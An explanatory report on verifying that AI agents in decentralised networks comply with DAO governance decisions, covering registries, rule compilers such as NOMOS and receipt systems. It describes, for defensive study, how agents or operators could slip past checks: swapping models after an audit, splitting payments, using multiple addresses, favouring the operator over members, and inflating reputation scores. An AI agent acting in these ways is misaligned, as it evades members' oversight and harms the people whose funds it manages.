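# Verifying that AI agents comply with governance decisions in decentralised networks

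## What compliance with a network's decision means

A decentralised network is a system whose participants share rules and records but have no single owner who can inspect or command them all. The members make decisions together, usually by voting. Some participants are now AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions, such as payments or messages, without anyone approving each one. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can change it. Agents ought to follow the rules that the members adopt, and compliance checking means finding out whether they do.

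Many such networks run on blockchains. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a blockchain as a bulletin board, a public log to which participants can add messages, called transactions, but from which nobody can remove any. Many computers keep the log and follow a common procedure to agree on the order of its entries. A smart contract is a program on the log that every participant's computer runs in the same way. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that votes and holds funds through smart contracts. Members' votes usually count in proportion to the tokens they hold.

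### On the chain and off it

When an agent pays someone from a DAO treasury held in a smart contract, the amount, destination, time and authorising account become public. The agent's instructions, the model behind it, the web pages it read and the offers it turned down stay on the operator's machines. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal model in which agents interact with the blockchain only by submitting transactions, so the chain can record nothing else about them.

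The rest stays off the blockchain because every validator (a participant who checks others' work) has to repeat every transaction, and blockchains charge fees to limit how much computation people put there. Running a large language model this way is not feasible for now. Facts from the outside world enter through an oracle, a service that reports them to smart contracts. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is true.

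### Four cryptographic tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a hash, a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A DAO can therefore identify an exact version of a many-gigabyte model by publishing only its hash.

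A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key and publishes the public one. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. Blockchains accept a transfer only if it is signed with the key that controls the paying account. The signature shows that someone or something with access to that key approved the transfer, but a payment the operator typed by hand would look exactly like one from the agent.

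A *commitment* lets an operator fix a statement now and reveal it later. To commit to a message *m*, she picks a random number *r* and publishes *c* = H(*m* ‖ *r*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two. Later she reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c*. She cannot swap in another message, because she would need a second input with the same hash. The random number keeps the message secret until then. Without it, someone who suspected that *m* was either "approve" or "reject" could hash both words and compare the results with *c*.

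A *Merkle tree* reduces a long list to a single hash. The builder hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Someone who holds only the root can confirm that a payment is in a list of eight if they receive that payment and three other hashes. For a list of about a million payments, they need twenty hashes. The proof shows that a record is in the list, but not that the list is complete. An operator could leave out an embarrassing action before building the tree and still have valid proofs for everything else.

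### Three different questions

"Did the agents comply?" runs together questions that need different evidence:

1. Was the decision enacted as voted?
2. Did the agent run the program its operator declared?
3. Did its behaviour stay within the rule?

Enactment can go wrong before any agent acts. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 public DAOs on Ethereum, chosen for the size of their treasuries in May 2024. Half of them vote on the chain, where a smart contract checks the tally and carries out the result once somebody calls the right function. The other 24 vote on an outside platform and rely on a trusted party to put the result into effect, usually several well-known members who jointly control a wallet. These members can overrule a vote by not acting on it. According to *Voting Biases in Decentralized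 Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), most DAOs now vote off the chain, so this dependence on a few people is typical.

If the members vote for a limit of 10,000 and the person who updates the contract enters 100,000, an agent that pays out 60,000 obeys the contract but breaks the decision. Not every gap between vote and outcome is a fault, though, because in 38 of the 48 DAOs somebody can cancel a proposal after its launch. The lending service Aave cancelled nine proposals that had already passed and been certified.

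A faithfully enacted decision can also be a bad one. In July 2024, a group of buyers who had collected over 680,000 voting tokens pushed a proposal through at Compound, another lending service. Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes and that the margin was under 50,000 votes. The proposal passed under the network's own procedure, so a checker who asked only whether the outcome matched the vote would have found no problem.

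The question about the program is whether this output is what the declared program produces from this input, which Allen and colleagues write as Output = Program(Input). They note that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another. One kind of evidence is attestation, a signed statement from trusted hardware that identifies the program the hardware ran.

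Even with perfect evidence of which model ran, a network may be unable to predict what the model will do. A simple bot that follows fixed rules can be formally proven to meet its specification, but Xia and colleagues observe that current proof systems cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Conversely, an operator might follow every payment rule for a year while secretly running an unapproved model, which would breach any rule about which programs may run.

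### The treasury rule

An invented decision will make this concrete. A DAO lets agents from a dozen operators pay suppliers and contributors out of the common treasury, and its members adopt a treasury rule with four clauses:

- **Clause A.** No payment may exceed 10,000 tokens.
- **Clause B.** No recipient may receive more than 50,000 tokens in any seven days.
- **Clause C.** Every agent must run the approved model behind the approved guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, actions or outputs against stated rules.
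- **Clause D.** Agents must not favour their operators over the members.

Anyone can check compliance with clause A from the payment alone, by reading the amount *x* from the chain and testing whether *x* ≤ 10,000.

Clause B limits payments to each recipient to a total of 50,000 in any seven-day period, so checking it requires the payment history. Xia and colleagues represent permissions as a function that takes an agent, a transaction and the current state of the blockchain and returns "allow" or "deny". The state doesn't affect the limit on single payments, but for the weekly cap it must include a running total for each recipient. For example, five payments of 10,000 to one supplier on Monday reach the cap, so paying that supplier one more token on Thursday breaks the rule.

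Adding up payments under clause B is easy, but identifying the recipient is harder because a blockchain records only addresses. A supplier with two addresses can collect 100,000 tokens in a week while each address stays within the cap. Evidence that one party controls both addresses may have to come from outside the chain.

The amounts are irrelevant to clause C. The DAO can publish hashes of the approved model and guardrail to fix what it approved, but the hashes are not evidence that those files ran. To link a specific payment order to those programs, an investigator would need an attestation, a mathematical proof of the computation, or a repeat of the computation that gives the same result. The evidence would also have to show that the model's payments go through the guardrail, because a guardrail running correctly on one server has no effect on payments the model sends from another.

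Clause D is the hardest to verify. Suppose an agent buys a report for 9,000 tokens from a firm that its operator partly owns, when a rival firm offered one for 7,000. The payment is below both limits, and the approved model made it behind the approved guardrail. Whether it breaks clause D depends on who owns the firm, whether the agent had any information about that, and how the two reports compare in quality. A single purchase would rarely be enough to tell. Several hundred might reveal a bias, provided that the operator had disclosed its interests and somebody had kept the rejected offers. Even then, a person or a panel would have to decide how much bias counts as favouritism.

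### Why the missing owner matters

A company that ran all of these agents could answer most such questions by looking. It would have the servers, the logs and the authority to switch things off. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, note that the common software frameworks for groups of agents assume exactly this: one organisation owns every agent, writes the rules and can inspect everything. Nobody can write instructions into an agent that belongs to someone else. (Both authors work at the NetX Foundation, and the paper promotes their own blockchain design, in which agents write their rules as smart contracts.)

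Ruan and Zhang offer a simple measure of the difficulty. If every software service in a system is a point and every connection between services is a line, the system's inspectability for a given person is the share of lines that person can see. Where several organisations take part, the share stays below one however hard anyone tries, because no organisation can see the others' internal connections. Ruan and Zhang say that recording all connections on a public blockchain would raise the share to one, but what happens inside each service would remain hidden without further evidence, such as attestation.

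Economists call the general situation the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another who knows more about how it is going. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies the theory to AI and distinguishes hidden information, where the delegate knows more than the principal about its own abilities or effort, from hidden action, where the delegate takes risks the principal would refuse, because others bear part of the consequences. The paper also lists several conflicts of interest, including collusion between a principal and its delegate against a third party. Clause D describes this collusion in almost the same words, with the operator as principal, its agent as delegate and the members as the third party that loses out.

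According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), these gaps exist both before an agent is chosen and after it has acted. Openness from the operator would help but might not close them, since it is an open scientific question how to find out what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports this accurately.

An approval can also become outdated. After passing an audit, an operator can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or loosen the guardrail. An operator who rents a model may not notice when the provider changes it under the same name. In each case, the approved hash stays on the blockchain but no longer matches what the operator is running. Evidence from the day of admission therefore does little to establish later compliance with clause C. New evidence has to come with each action, or often enough that a swap would be risky.

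### Preventing a breach and detecting one

The treasury contract can enforce clause A by refusing any payment above 10,000 tokens, whatever the agent intends. It can also enforce the weekly cap for each address. A check that an action must pass before it takes effect is a gate. A gate controls only what passes through it, so if the DAO hands tokens to an agent's own wallet for convenience, the treasury contract can no longer control how the agent spends them.

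Detection happens after a breach, which is often too late on a blockchain because transfers are irreversible. It can still deter breaches if the operator has something to lose, such as a deposit, and if someone can trace the breach to the operator. Detection is probably the main option for clause D, because no contract can identify favouritism from a payment order, and trying to block it at that point would also block many honest purchases. For clause C, the contract might refuse any order without an attestation, or the network might inspect a sample later.

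Some DAOs delay the execution of their own votes after the result is known. In the study by Pahari and colleagues, nine of the DAOs that vote on-chain have no such delay, and the rest wait between one and three days. A delay is useful only if someone is watching and has the power to act. The same study counts ten attacks in which the attacker acquired enough tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. One of the successful attacks was on Yuan Finance, which also had a vetoer, but the vetoer did not cancel the proposal.

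### An early proposal: ETHOS

In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (December 2024), Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues tried to combine these parts into one scheme for AI agents everywhere. The scheme, ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), centres on a global registry that links each agent's digital identity to its audit results and performance records. The registry sorts agents into four risk tiers. The scheme bans agents in the "unacceptable" tier, such as those for mass surveillance. High-risk agents face audits and continuous monitoring, moderate-risk agents must meet disclosure, privacy and bias requirements, and minimal-risk agents need only self-certification and basic compliance. Financial management is among the examples of high risk, so the treasury agents would presumably belong in that tier.

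An agent that passes its assessment receives a certificate as a "soulbound" token, which its holder cannot transfer. If a breach is discovered, a smart contract flags or revokes the certificate. Validators put up deposits, which they lose if they file false reports. A DAO of developers, regulators, auditors, ethicists and users oversees the system and votes on risk thresholds and whether to approve high-risk agents. Experts' votes carry extra weight in their own fields.

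Much of this is sensible as a list of parts, but the step where a breach "comes to light" is a problem. Revocation is automatic once a contract receives the finding, but somebody has to make the finding first, and for clause D making it is nearly all of the work. Chaffer and colleagues propose storing the inputs, parameters and "logical reasoning" behind every decision on the blockchain, with trusted hardware generating the logs. They do not explain how anyone would establish that the stated reasoning actually drove the choice. They also give no costs or error rates, because they built no prototype and ran no test. They call the work conceptual, acknowledge the lack of empirical validation and suggest pilot programmes, for instance in finance.

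The general idea still attracts interest. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026), an October column, describes a "proof of control" standard from the Advanced AI Society that would require agents to prove they have authority for what they do. The Linux Foundation hosts the standard's first version. The column does not report any trial of it.

Some of the infrastructure exists at scale. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2025), with figures updated to 1 September 2026, counts 530,266 agent registrations across 16 blockchains under a common identity standard launched in January 2026. Anyone can register without the vetting that ETHOS called for, and the pattern on some chains suggests that people are opening many accounts in the hope of free tokens. Among 855 classified projects, the survey found none that reported having agents in production that monitor whether a network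 carries out what its members voted for.

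## Turning a vote into rules a machine can check

The treasury rule that the members adopt is four sentences of English. A smart contract cannot enforce English, so someone has to turn "no payment may exceed 10,000 tokens" into a stored number and a comparison. Someone drafts the rule, the members vote on it, someone translates it into code, ideally someone checks the code against the text, and the network activates the code. An amendment goes through the same steps again. Mistakes or deliberate manipulation can enter at each handover.

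### What voters read and what the contract executes

In a DAO that votes on-chain, members usually read a description of the proposal in ordinary language. The proposal also includes call data, a string of bytes that a smart contract will execute if the vote passes. The call data identifies a function, such as "transfer", and the values to use. The contract that counts the votes cannot interpret the description, so it will execute whatever call data came with it.

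Members of The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum in 2016, could check a proposal's bytecode by hand. DAO Wiki's *How to verify a Proposals bytecode* gives the example of a proposal to set a deposit at 11 ether. A member generated the expected bytes, copied the proposal's actual bytes from a public website and looked for differences. The bytes begin with e33734fd, which identifies the function, and end with 98a7d9b8314c0000, which is hexadecimal for 11 followed by eighteen zeros, because Ethereum counts in units of 10⁻¹⁸ ether.

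Those zeros are easy to get wrong. If the treasury's token also has eighteen decimal places, the limit in clause A must appear in the contract as 10²². A programmer who assumes six decimal places will enter 10¹⁰, which is a hundred-millionth of a token, and the contract will reject almost every payment. Assuming eighteen places for a token that has six makes the limit so high that it never applies.

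API3, a DAO that supplies data to smart contracts, automated the comparison. API3 DAO's *Proposal Verifier* (2020) takes the call data that created a vote and checks the target contract, the function, its parameters and the money sent against a specification file for that proposal. The file is much easier to read than the bytes, but it isn't the description that most members see. One executed API3 DAO proposal transferred 56,779 USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, for operations from November 2022 to January 2023. If the description had given that figure while the specification and the call data both contained 65,779, the verifier would have reported a match. (The proposal's title begins with "CORRECTED", which suggests that somebody caught a mistake in an earlier version.)

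A comparison also has to cover all of the call data. Zellic's audit finding *The authority can execute majority-consented proposals with arbitrary data* describes a flaw in MetaVesT, a set of contracts for token grants. MetaVesT hashed only the last 32 bytes of the call data and compared that hash with the one in the approved proposal, so anything before those bytes could differ from what the majority had accepted. Zellic rated the flaw high in severity but low in likelihood.

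Votes held off-chain have a weaker link to the code. *Snapshot_CheckSnapExists*, a module of the Powers governance toolkit, looks up a proposal on the voting platform Snapshot and checks it for a given choice, such as "Yes". The module has fields for the calls to execute, but the documentation marks them as unused, so it can check the proposal without linking the vote to any particular code.

Other tools help people see what they are voting for. One from the auditing firm ChainSecurity turns the raw data of a Compound proposal into readable function calls, including those forwarded to other chains. Readers may still not see what a call will do, since one function can trigger many others. The project *Verifiable DAO Risk Agent* therefore executes the proposal on a private copy of the blockchain, compares the state before and after, and signs a report on the differences. The actual results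 could differ from the simulation, because the real chain may have changed by the time the proposal takes effect.

### AgentCity's six stages

Each of these tools examines a single action. The treasury rule must govern thousands of later payments, so its translation needs logic as well as values. AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang's blockchain design, has a procedure for this in which agents make the rules. Most of its "laws" are contracts that divide a job into tasks, each with a budget, a deadline and a quality threshold.

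1. An agent submits a proposal in ordinary language with at least five sponsors.
2. The agents deliberate. A system-provided agent publishes performance data, the participants take a straw poll, and they then discuss the proposal in random order for up to three rounds.
3. The agents rank all the options. At least 60% must take part, and each has one vote regardless of its deposit or reputation. The option that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons wins.
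4. An automatic check tests the winner against a constitution written by humans. It covers the budget, whether agents are capable of the work, the separation of powers and the consistency of dependencies between tasks.
5. Another system-provided agent, the Codifier, selects a contract template from a registry and fills in the approved values.
6. A program compares each value in the finished contract with the approved proposal. Any mismatch leads to automatic rejection.

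Ruan and Zhang modelled the last stage on API3's verifier. For the treasury rule, this stage would check three numbers: 10,000, 50,000 and seven. It would catch a Codifier that entered 100,000 as the payment limit, but it would miss a template that reset every recipient's weekly total on Monday morning, because the seven would still match. The template contains the logic, and AgentCity's agents cannot change templates or add new ones.

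The design's threat model also assumes that the Codifier is trustworthy and has not been compromised. Ruan and Zhang list joint codification by several parties and formal verification of the compiled code as future work.

None of this has a track record. In the April 2026 version of the paper, Ruan and Zhang describe a pre-registered experiment, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses before seeing any data. The main part has 200 agents and four configurations, each repeated ten times. They had not yet chosen a language model, and they reported that the experiments were in progress. Pilot studies used five agents and mock contracts. No results appear to have followed, so AgentCity remains a design. Even a successful experiment might reveal little about translation, because the share of contracts that pass the final comparison is only a secondary measure with no hypothesis about it. Few other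 projects are working on rules for agents. Among 750 blockchain and AI projects with a usable description, Shen and colleagues found 11 that describe governance of agents.

### Languages for rules

A template works for rules that somebody anticipated. For anything else, the DAO needs a policy language, a restricted notation that a program can evaluate. Many such languages build a rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. For clause A, the trigger is a payment request, the condition is an amount above 10,000 and the response is a refusal. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites results for AgentSpec, a rule language for AI agents. When a language model wrote rules for agents that act in physical environments, precision was 95.56% and recall was 70.96%. Nearly all the generated rules were right, but the model missed almost three in ten of those it should have produced.

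In a permission language such as Cedar, a policy lists who may perform which operation on which resource under which conditions. A program checks each request against the policies and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the notation is limited, software can analyse a whole set of policies before anyone uses it. Cedar's analyser, for example, can find policies that conflict or can never have an effect.

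Clause B depends on earlier payments, so it needs a language whose rules can refer to past events. Such a language might express "no payment before two approvals" or "no more than 50,000 in seven days".

In readable pseudocode, the first two clauses of the treasury rule might look like this:

```
when an agent requests payment p:

    # Clause A
    if p.amount > 10,000:
        refuse p

    # Clause B
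    recent = all treasury payments q where
                 recipient(q) = recipient(p)
             and q.time > p.time - 7 days
    if total(recent) + p.amount > 50,000:
        refuse p
```

The program is short, but its author had to make several decisions that the members never voted on.

### Choices the vote left open

The pseudocode uses a rolling window, which looks back exactly seven days from each payment. A programmer might prefer fixed weeks from Monday to Sunday because they are cheaper on a blockchain. The contract would need to store only one running total per recipient and the date of the last reset, while an exact rolling window requires the time and amount of every recent payment. But with fixed weeks, a supplier could receive 50,000 tokens on Sunday evening and another 50,000 on Monday morning. The phrase "in any seven days" fits the rolling window better, but a member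 thinking of a weekly budget could easily have read it as fixed weeks.

It is harder to decide what the function called "recipient" should return. If it returns the blockchain address, suppliers with two addresses can still get around the cap. If it looks up the firm in a registry, somebody has to maintain the registry and decide what counts as one firm, including whether two subsidiaries share a cap. A registry can also wrongly treat separate recipients as one. If it listed a payroll company as the recipient, ten contributors paid through that company would share a single allowance of 50,000.

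The pseudocode adds up payments from the whole treasury. If each operator's agent kept its own total instead, twelve agents could together send one supplier 600,000 tokens in a week without any of them sending more than 50,000.

Clause A also has a gap. An agent can settle an invoice for 30,000 with three payments of 10,000 in the same minute. Each payment is within the limit and the total is within the weekly cap. This is acceptable if the members only wanted to limit the damage from a single error. If they wanted someone to look at large purchases, splitting the payment avoids that review.

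Finally, the members voted to prohibit payments that exceed the cap, but they didn't decide how a program should respond to a request for one. It could refuse the payment, pay as much as the cap allows, or hold the request until a person approves it.

One remedy is to vote on worked cases along with the text. The proposal could list a dozen payments and the correct verdict for each. For example, if an agent makes five payments on Sunday and attempts a sixth on Monday, each of 10,000, the list might say that the sixth should be refused. Anyone could then run the translated rule on those cases. The list would not settle every question, but it would reveal disagreements while members could still act on them.

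### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Such disagreements arise even with very simple laws. Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper written with Lisa Shay and John Nelson, at a conference at Stanford Law School in April 2013, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, the researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of the speed limits. Each programmer separately wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

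The law on speeding, which looks at least as precise as clause A, does not define one instance of speeding because a police officer with a speed gun rarely needs to know. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers had to decide whether consecutive measurements above the limit were separate offences or a single one, and consider whether duration should affect the severity. If a sensor takes one reading per second, driving continuously above the limit for ten minutes could count as 600 offences or as one. According to a summary on Slashdot, the results quickly became unreasonable without a human to filter them.

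The treasury rule will have the same problem once somebody attaches a penalty to it. Suppose an agent reaches the weekly cap, then sends a supplier forty payments in one afternoon from its own wallet, outside the treasury contract. The operator might owe one penalty or forty, and clause B does not specify which.

### NOMOS

A language model could translate the decision into rules. Yu and colleagues at a company called Corners built NOMOS (preprint, October 2026) to turn a written policy into rules that a simple program can apply to every tool call. A tool is a function that an agent can use, such as "cancel booking".

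NOMOS has four passes. PARSE splits the policy document into clauses and records the section that each came from. EXTRACT is the only pass that uses a language model. For each clause, the model selects a condition from a fixed list and names the tools to which it applies. Because the model's answers vary, EXTRACT runs five times, and a later vote discards rules that only a minority of the runs produced. RESOLVE compares the names in each rule with the published list of tools and their inputs, then repairs or rejects rules that cannot work. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with its original sentence attached, and reports every repair and rejection.

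RESOLVE turned out to be necessary. The model turned the sentence requiring authentication before any action into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer had authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the start. Another rule required the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status.

Yu and colleagues counted these defects on two customer-service policies from τ²-bench, a public benchmark. For an airline, EXTRACT produced 79 candidate rules, and RESOLVE repaired or rejected 29 (37%). For a retailer, it repaired or rejected 7 of 53 (13%). After merging duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A more powerful commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, including a rule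 that would have refused every call to any of the 14 airline tools.

RESOLVE can show that a rule is able to function, but not that it has the right meaning. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time such a request makes sense. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the benchmark had scored as successful.

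They then measured how often agents broke the policies, using separate hand-written rules. The agents ran on an open 26-billion-parameter model and attempted each of 50 airline tasks five times and each of 114 retail tasks four times. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of the agent's 353 state-changing calls broke a rule without NOMOS, compared with 2.6% of 116 calls with it. In retail, the rate fell from 30.8% of 611 calls to 6.9% of 582.

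Those baseline figures depend heavily on how one rule is interpreted, and the speed-limit programmers faced much the same choice. The policies require the customer to confirm an action before the agent takes it. The published rates assume that a customer who says "yes" to a list of three changes still has to confirm each one separately. If one "yes" covers the whole list, the airline agent's violation rate without NOMOS drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, and the retail agent's from 30.8% to 13.6%. NOMOS reduces violations under either interpretation.

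The tests also uncovered wrongful refusals. Yu and colleagues examined 109 calls that NOMOS would have refused in conversations that the benchmark counted as successful. A second language model classified 57 of these calls as permissible. Of those 57 refusals, 48 depended on how to read the confirmation requirement, six were correct according to the records, and three were mistakes. There was a fourth mistake elsewhere in the sample. All four occurred because the airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but allows cabin upgrades, and the rule blocked both.

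The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed it. They had also missed two retail violations, a refund to the wrong card and an exchange of an item for itself. Adding rules for these raised NOMOS's measured violation rate in retail from 3.3% to the published 6.9%. Human translation is therefore not an error-free standard. NOMOS also extracted candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy.

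NOMOS would probably handle clause A easily. For clause B, someone would first have to add a condition such as "this payment takes the recipient over the weekly cap" to the fixed list and write a small program to evaluate it. The choice between a rolling window and a fixed week would be made inside that program, which RESOLVE does not examine. AgentCity's templates have the same limitation. In both systems, people decide the meaning in advance, and the automatic comparison covers the rest.

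### Which version was in force

Suppose an auditor finds that an agent paid 9,000 tokens to a supplier in March, and that the members have since lowered the limit in clause A to 8,000. She has to judge the payment by the limit that applied at the time. If the treasury contract stores the limit, the blockchain's log records both the payment and the amendment, and their order shows which limit the contract used.

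Rules in a guardrail on an operator's server are harder to check, because the payment alone does not show which rule file the guardrail had loaded. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a framework called AgentBound that records this. The agent's owner writes and signs a set of rules called a constitution. Each version has a number and a hash, and nobody can alter it afterwards, so any change requires a new version.

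Before an agent acts, the AgentBound service checks the action against the constitution, the permissions the owner has delegated to the agent, and a description of the action from the site where it will take effect. The strictest of the three verdicts applies. The service then issues a receipt that contains the action, the verdicts, the constitution's version number and hash, and references to the other two documents. The agent signs the receipt, then the service countersigns it. Months later, an auditor can retrieve the exact documents and repeat the evaluation, which should give the same verdict.

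AgentBound has no equivalent of NOMOS's compiler. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends completely on the quality of the constitutions, and leave automatic drafting for future work. NOMOS attaches the original sentence to every rule, so an auditor can trace a refusal back to the policy text. A DAO would need both links, from the payment to the rule version and from the rule version to the words that members approved. It would also need a substitute for the owner's signature, most naturally by having the vote itself write the hash of the approved rule file to the blockchain. It is not yet clear how well AgentBound works, because Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark but report no measurements.

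A receipt shows which version of the constitution the service used, but that version may not be the one in force. AgentBound fetches the latest constitution at the start of each work cycle. If an agent's cycle lasts a day and the members amend the rule at noon, the agent may follow the old version until the next morning and still produce valid receipts. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the hash in the receipt with the hash that was active on the blockchain when the payment took effect.

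An agent might decide on a payment at 11:59, just before an amendment takes effect at noon, and validators might add the payment to the log at 12:01. The amendment should therefore specify whether the time of decision or the time of execution determines which rules apply. The waiting period that many DAOs observe after a vote gives operators time to load the new rules before they take effect.

An amendment to clause B can affect payments made before it passed. Suppose a supplier receives 40,000 tokens on Monday and the members lower the weekly cap to 30,000 on Wednesday. Monday's payments complied with the rule at the time, but the pseudocode above would still count them against the new cap and refuse the supplier any further payment until the following Monday. Some members might consider this correct, while others would want the new cap to apply only to new payments.

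The version also has to include everything that can change a verdict. Suppose a registry identifies the firm behind each address. If two addresses are linked to the same firm on Tuesday, repeating the check could make Monday's payments look like a breach, even though the limits and the program are unchanged. So the hash should cover the registry as it stood at the time, along with the template and the program behind each condition.

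## Linking actions to agents and keeping a reliable record

Once an auditor knows which version of the treasury rule applied to a payment, she has to find out who made the payment. A signature ties the payment to a key, a registry ties the key to an agent, and a declaration of ownership ties the agent to an operator who can answer for it. If any of these links fails, the DAO may be able to prove a breach but unable to hold anyone responsible.

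### From a payment to a responsible operator

A signature is the most reliable link between an action and an agent, but keys are easy to copy and share. Suppose an operator runs three agents from one wallet, and one of them overpays a supplier that the operator partly owns. The blockchain shows which wallet paid, but not which agent chose the supplier. The operator's logs might show which agent it was, but the DAO would have to trust those logs.

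Shared wallets may be common. Newer kinds of account can give an agent limited authority that its owner can withdraw, but Shen and colleagues found that only 2 of 560 code repositories mentioned either of the two relevant Ethereum standards. They conclude that the great majority of agents sign with an ordinary key or use their operator's wallet. When Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to match payments to agents in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, they had to discard payments to any wallet that several agents had declared. They also traced 669 customer reviews that cited a payment. In 668 cases, the money had gone to one escrow contract that serves a whole marketplace, so the payment did not identify the agent.

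The link from key to agent can break when an identity is transferred. Under ERC-8004, the identity standard launched in January 2026, each identity is a unique token that its holder can sell, and the agent's reviews stay attached to it. An operator could behave well for a year and then sell the identity, with its good record, to someone who intends to cheat. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would block all transfers, much as ETHOS does with its certificates. The owner could then no longer sell the token openly, but could still sell the private key.

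The operator can also replace the model without changing the agent's key, identity or reviews, or any model hash that the operator put in the registration. In the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the language model is not part of an agent's signature, although agents can behave very differently with different models.

The last link is the weakest, because the registry identifies an owner only by a blockchain address. An operator could put another company's name in the agent's description or pay someone else to hold the token. Ownership records can also mislead without any fraud, because a platform that registers an agent doesn't necessarily run it. Xiong and colleagues found that one account associated with a platform called Nookplot had received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to other addresses.

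Even an honest declaration may leave responsibility unclear. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the legal principal remains a person or institution, but that the agent may depend on a model provider, a data provider, a wallet operator and an oracle, each with its own suppliers. After a bad payment, they could all blame one another. A DAO could avoid much of this by admitting an agent only after a named party signs a statement accepting responsibility for whatever the agent's keys do. The agent's key should also sign the statement, so that nobody can claim an agent they do not control. Somebody still has to check that the named party exists, because a smart contract can't do this from blockchain data.

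### How the three ERC-8004 registries work

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three registries, each a smart contract deployed once per blockchain. The deployed version differs in some details from earlier drafts of the specification.

An owner enters an agent in the *identity registry* by calling a function on the contract. The contract issues a token with the next free number and stores a link to a registration file, which lists the agent's name, description and services. The owner can also add the link later. To name a new wallet for the agent's payments, the owner must supply a signature from that wallet, and selling the identity clears the setting, so nobody can claim a wallet they do not control. According to the specification, however, the registry cannot guarantee that the advertised services work or are harmless.

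In the *reputation registry*, a client reviews an agent by submitting the agent's number, a value and two tags that describe what the value measures, such as "uptime". The client can also add a link to a file of further evidence, along with the file's hash. The contract rejects reviews from the agent's registered owner and from addresses the owner has authorised to manage the agent. If a client revokes a review, it stays visible but is marked as revoked. The treasury DAO would supply a list of reviewers and a tag, and the contract would return the average of the matching values.

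An earlier draft also required the agent's side to sign a permission before a client could leave a review. The deployed contract does not require this. The permission would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's score, but it would have done little to stop an owner from inflating it, because the owner could have authorised fake clients and withheld permission from anyone likely to complain.

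The *validation registry* records checks of an agent's work. The owner names a validator and submits a hash of the data needed to check a job. The validator might repeat the job or verify a proof, then record a verdict. This is useful for advertising an agent's quality but poorly suited to compliance checking, because in the published draft only the owner or an authorised address can request a check. An operator could submit only the compliant purchases and send them to a friendly validator. To prevent this, the DAO would have to choose both the jobs and the validators.

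### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers who appeared to be Sybil identities, where one party controls many identities and presents them as independent.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
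| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract describes the services in the second row as "live", but the figures count services declared in a valid file, so the share that would respond to a request may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations never received a link to a file.

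The Sybil flag is also indirect. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address to the account that first sent it money for transaction fees, and flagged reviewers whose funding had a common source. An exchange paying out to many unrelated customers could produce the same pattern, so the flag does not prove common control. Some of the reviewers' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one source funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the chain's total.

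Faking a score is cheap because the registry returns a simple average and accepts almost any number. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single review with the value

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

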